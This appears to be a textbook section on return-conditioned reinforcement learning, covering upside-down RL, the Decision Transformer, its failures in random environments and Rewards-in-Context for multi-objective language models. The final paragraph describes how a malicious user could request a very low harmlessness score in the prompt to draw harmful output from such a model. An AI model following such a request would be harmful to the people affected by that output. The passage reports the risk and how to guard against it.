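The networks in the last section received rewards they had already earned as input. A network can also learn to follow a reward command, which specifies how much reward to earn. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), Schmidhuber proposed training agents to follow commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". The name refers to reversing a Q-function, which predicts the return from an action, so that the network takes a desired return as input and outputs an action.

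### Turning records into instructions

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm.

1. The agent acts at random for a few episodes and stores what happened.
2. For a moment in a stored episode, a program adds up the rewards from there to the end and counts the steps. Suppose the hospital robot turned left and earned 6 over the next 8 steps. That record becomes an example of how to obey "earn 6 in 8 steps" from that position, and the right answer is "turn left".
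3. The network learns to predict the action from the state and the command.
4. The agent asks itself for a return between the average of its best episodes and one standard deviation above it. It acts on that command, stores the new episodes and goes back to step 2.

Training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, dₜ, hₜ; θ)

where dₜ is the desired return and hₜ is the number of steps left. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which every example has a known answer. Unlike a policy-gradient update, it has no advantage to scale each example, because an episode that earned 0 is a perfectly good example of how to earn 0. Srivastava and colleagues did favour high returns in another way, by storing only the best episodes.

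The command changes as the agent acts. If the robot has to earn a reward of 6 in 8 steps and earns 2 on the first step, the next command is to earn 4 in 7 steps.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the method with standard algorithms on four tasks, with 20 runs each. On a lunar lander it did about as well as deep Q-learning and worse than a policy-gradient method. It beat both on a video game. On a simulated swimmer it beat two standard methods and matched a third. It was slow to learn to balance a double pendulum, and some runs failed. When the experimenters held back all rewards until the end of each episode, the method kept much of its performance, while the other algorithms became unstable, slowed down or failed.

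They also gave one trained lander commands for a range of returns, and the returns it obtained correlated with the commanded ones at about 0.98. Results were very inconsistent when the command was just one more input, so they used networks in which the command scales other signals, which makes it hard to ignore.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, left out the exploration and trained on a fixed record of other agents' behaviour, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. Their network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It reads the last few dozen steps as a sequence,

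…, R̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, R̂ₜ, sₜ

and predicts the next action, aₜ. R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the undiscounted sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. In training, the record supplies it. In use, the engineer chooses the first value, and a program subtracts each reward as it arrives.

With 1% of the available data, the Decision Transformer outscored conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading offline method, in two of four Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. It came close in Pong but lost in Qbert, scoring 15 to CQL's 104 on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. Across nine sets of recorded movements from simulated robots, it averaged 74.7 to CQL's 63.9.

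Chen and colleagues also tested a control network that imitates only the best 10% of the record and receives no requested return. On eight sets of robot data it averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. With plenty of data, asking for a high return therefore did little more than select the good episodes. On Atari, where data was scarce, the control did much worse, probably because the Decision Transformer could also learn from the episodes the control discarded.

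A Decision Transformer takes reward as an input at every step, but it isn't a reward-maximiser in Wei Dai's sense. If someone asks it for a low return, it will select actions aimed at getting one.

### The gamble

Suppose that in each episode an agent chooses once between a safe action that gives a reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The gamble's average reward is 1. A record of 1,000 episodes, half of them gambles, would typically contain 500 rewards of 5, about 50 of 10 and about 450 of 0.

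| Request | Matching episodes | What the network learns to do | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 gambles | Always gamble | 1 |
| 5 | 500 safe actions | Always play safe | 5 |
| 0 | 450 gambles | Always gamble | 1 |

When asked for 10, the network gambles every time, because only gambles ever produced 10. Its training never combined the 50 wins with the 450 losses, which carry a different label. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the general rule as

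π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where g is the requested return and β is the behaviour in the record. For the gamble and a request of 10, that is 0.5 × 0.1/0.05 = 1. A larger record leaves these proportions alone, so more data doesn't help.

Here the engineer can avoid the problem by asking for 5, but only if they know which returns the agent can reach reliably. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, no request works. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, with a reward of 0 otherwise, but the record contains the good action only 10% of the time. Episodes with the good action and a reward of 1 then make up 9% of the record, and so do episodes with the bad action and a reward of 1. A network asked for 1 therefore picks between the actions at random and averages 0.5, while always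 taking the good action would average 0.9. A network asked for 0 takes the bad action almost every time.

This problem mostly didn't show up in the early benchmarks. As Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck*, Atari games and simulated robots are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so an action sequence that earned a high return once will usually earn it again.

### Repairs for random environments

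Schmidhuber had already suggested labelling each action with its average reward instead of the reward it happened to get. All 500 gambles would then be labelled 1, and the highest label in the record would be 5, for the safe action. If chance also affects which state comes next, he proposed computing the averages by dynamic programming, a family of methods that includes Q-learning. He concedes that this adopts central parts of traditional reinforcement learning, even though he advises designers in his paper's subtitle not to predict rewards.

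Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, finds suitable averages when there are too many states to list. One network sorts the recorded episodes into groups, and a second predicts each next state from the history, the action and the group. The first network is trained to form groups that don't help with that prediction but still carry information about the agent's actions. "Gambled" is an acceptable group, but "gambled and won" is not, because it reveals what happens next. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains a Decision Transformer on the new labels.

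They tested it on a three-action gambling task, on Connect Four against an opponent that makes random mistakes, and on a simplified version of the puzzle 2048. The best possible average on each is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is doubtful, because the paper's text gives its best average in that game as 0.2. On 2048, training on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them did not help the ordinary Decision Transformer, but it brought ESPER's results closer to what the experimenters had requested. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to their settings.

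ESPER also checks its groups only against the next state, so it could miss luck that shows up only in the reward. To prevent this, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, replace the requested return with a learned code for the agent's future behaviour, and during training they penalise any information in it about random rewards or random next states. In use, the system draws many codes, predicts the average return of each and acts on the one with the highest prediction. They report significantly better results than the Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

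All three repairs work by putting a prediction of average return back into the method. This is a sensible tradeoff, but the method loses part of the simplicity that made it attractive.

### What the record has to contain

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how far the average return can fall short of the request, even with unlimited data:

shortfall ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and α is the share of recorded episodes that achieved the requested return. With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one episode in a thousand achieved the return, the limit rises to about 100, which guarantees nothing because the total reward can't exceed 10.

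Without randomness the shortfall disappears, but the network may still need an enormous number of training episodes. In one deterministic example with H steps per episode, the returns that identify the right first action are so rare that learning it takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, or ten billion when H is 20.

A related weakness is in stitching, which means combining parts of different recorded trips. Suppose one trip earned 5 before the lift and 0 after it, and another earned 0 before the lift and 5 after it. A robot could earn 10 by following the first trip to the lift and the second from there on. Q-learning can find this route, because it learns that the lift leads to a further 5 and passes that value back to the start. A network asked for 10 at the start was trained on no example with that label. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, in general, return-conditioned networks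 cannot stitch trips together even with unlimited data.

Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) devotes a chapter to the Decision Transformer and its descendants and calls stitching "the central limitation". It covers variants aimed at the problem, including QDT and Elastic DT, and lists versions that learn online or play several games among the current frontiers. Work on theoretical guarantees has also continued, as in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025). The 2026 methods for language models described earlier, however, still use reward as a training signal.

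### Several target scores in one prompt

Schmidhuber's commands could contain several numbers, such as a small amount of pain and a small amount of time, and his network also received the latest reward vector as an input. Srivastava and colleagues tested only scalar rewards. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied the vector version to language models.

The method starts from a set of prompts and responses. Separate scoring models rate each response on qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a program rescales the scores and writes them after the prompt. The model then learns to predict the response from the prompt and the scores. Poor responses stay in the data as examples of low scores. As in upside-down reinforcement learning, the scores remain separate inputs during this training instead of being combined into one number, and the loss depends only on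 the words of the response.

Most responses in the data had middling scores, and few were near the Pareto front. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model write 20,000 new responses. For each one, they requested the highest value on every score but one and a random value on the other. They then rated the responses with the scoring models, kept those in roughly the top 30% on at least one score, and trained the model on them.

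A user can give preference weights instead of target scores, and a formula turns the weights into targets. With two scores, a weight of at least 0.5 sets the target to the highest value in the data, and a smaller weight w sets it 2w of the way from the lowest value to the highest. If both scores run from −2 to 3, weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness give targets of 3 and 0. A simpler formula, which places each target w of the way along its range, gave worse results. With equal weights, it would set both targets to 0.5, and a model that met them would write a mediocre response even if it could write a better one.

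The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on two tasks: answering users as an assistant and summarising Reddit posts. On 2,000 test prompts per task, Rewards-in-Context reached better combinations of scores than rewarded soups or ordinary reinforcement learning with a weighted sum. It was also much cheaper on the assistant task:

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one model for each of five settings | 1,477 |
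| Rewarded soups, two models | 623 |
| Rewards-in-Context, original data only | 54 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two rounds of new responses | 153 |

The saving of about 90% applies to an engineer who wants five trade-offs. One weighted-sum model takes about 295 hours, so the saving for a single fixed trade-off is closer to half. The same scoring models supplied both the training labels and the test results, so the comparison measures how highly those models score each method's outputs, which may differ from what people prefer.

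### Target scores or preference weights

In Rewards-in-Context, the user supplies weights, but the model receives target scores as input. Other systems give the weights to the policy directly. In training, an engineer can draw a new pair of weights for each episode, include them in the policy's input, and use them to combine the rewards into the training signal. Vamplew and colleagues describe a 2024 language model, built by Kaiwen Wang and others, whose parameters depend on preference weights in this way. Its designers demonstrated it with three objectives for summarising text.

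In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine whose input includes the weights of a weighted sum fetches only the treasures worth 1 and 124, whatever the weights are. If its input includes a target return instead, as in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, it can be asked for (−17, 74). The benchmark suits such requests because nothing in it is random.

In the gamble, the policy that takes weights as input has the advantage instead. It still trains on average returns, so it learns to take the safe 5, while a policy that takes targets as input needs one of the repairs.

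Weights can also always be satisfied, since some policy is best for every setting, whereas a target may be unreachable or needlessly low. If someone asks for (5, 5), a hospital robot that takes targets as input will drive in the dominated stop-start style, which no positive weights would produce. But a target describes the result the user wants, while the effect of a weight is harder to predict. With the robot's three good policies, any weight on speed between about 0.43 and 0.63 produces brisk driving, and a weight slightly outside that range produces a completely different policy.

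### Combinations missing from the data

The main benefit claimed for both designs is that a user can change the trade-off without retraining. The evidence supports this well for trade-offs that resemble the training data. New combinations are a harder test, and they arise easily with several scores. If 10% of responses reach the top level on one score, and the scores are independent, 1% reach it on two and 0.1% on three. The shares are even smaller when the scores conflict. Yang and colleagues round each score to one decimal place, so a range from −3 to 3 has 61 levels. Three scores have about 227,000 combinations, more than the 160,000 prompts in the assistant data.

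A network doesn't need an example of every combination, because it can interpolate between similar ones. It can sometimes also exceed its data, as in Seaquest, where Chen and colleagues got higher returns than any in the data by asking for them. But their reward was a scalar, so asking for more had a clear direction. Suppose the robot has learned from trips that returned (10, 1), (7, 6) and (3, 9), and someone asks for (10, 9). No policy achieves that, and the training objective doesn't specify which score to lower. The robot might dash, creep along or do something worse than either.

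Rewards-in-Context makes such a request whenever a user gives two scores equal weight, because its formula then sets both targets to their highest values. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on a prompt, no response can reach both targets. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the model usually handles this well, since its average scores at such settings were still better than those of the other methods. Their version trained only on the original data, which had few examples near the front, is the closest thing to a test of unseen combinations. It produced a respectable front, so the model can interpolate to some extent, and training on new responses near the front improved the result.

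A stricter test would remove every response that scores highly on both measures from the training data, train the model, and request that combination. If the results matched those of a model that had seen such responses, the claim would hold for new trade-offs too. Until someone shows this, a user who asks for an unusual combination should check the scores of the responses.

Unseen weights are usually safer than unseen targets. If the robot has trained with weights on speed of 0, 0.5 and 1, its training has already covered the best policy for every weight in between, because there are only three best policies across the whole range. It still has to learn at which weights to switch between them, and if it gets this wrong, the user gets a policy that is good for different preferences from their own.

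Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could exploit the adjustable trade-off by putting harmful target scores in the prompt. Their model has learned from poor responses with accurate labels, so its training has prepared it to follow a request for a very low harmlessness score. To prevent this, a developer has to either restrict which scores users can request or filter the responses.
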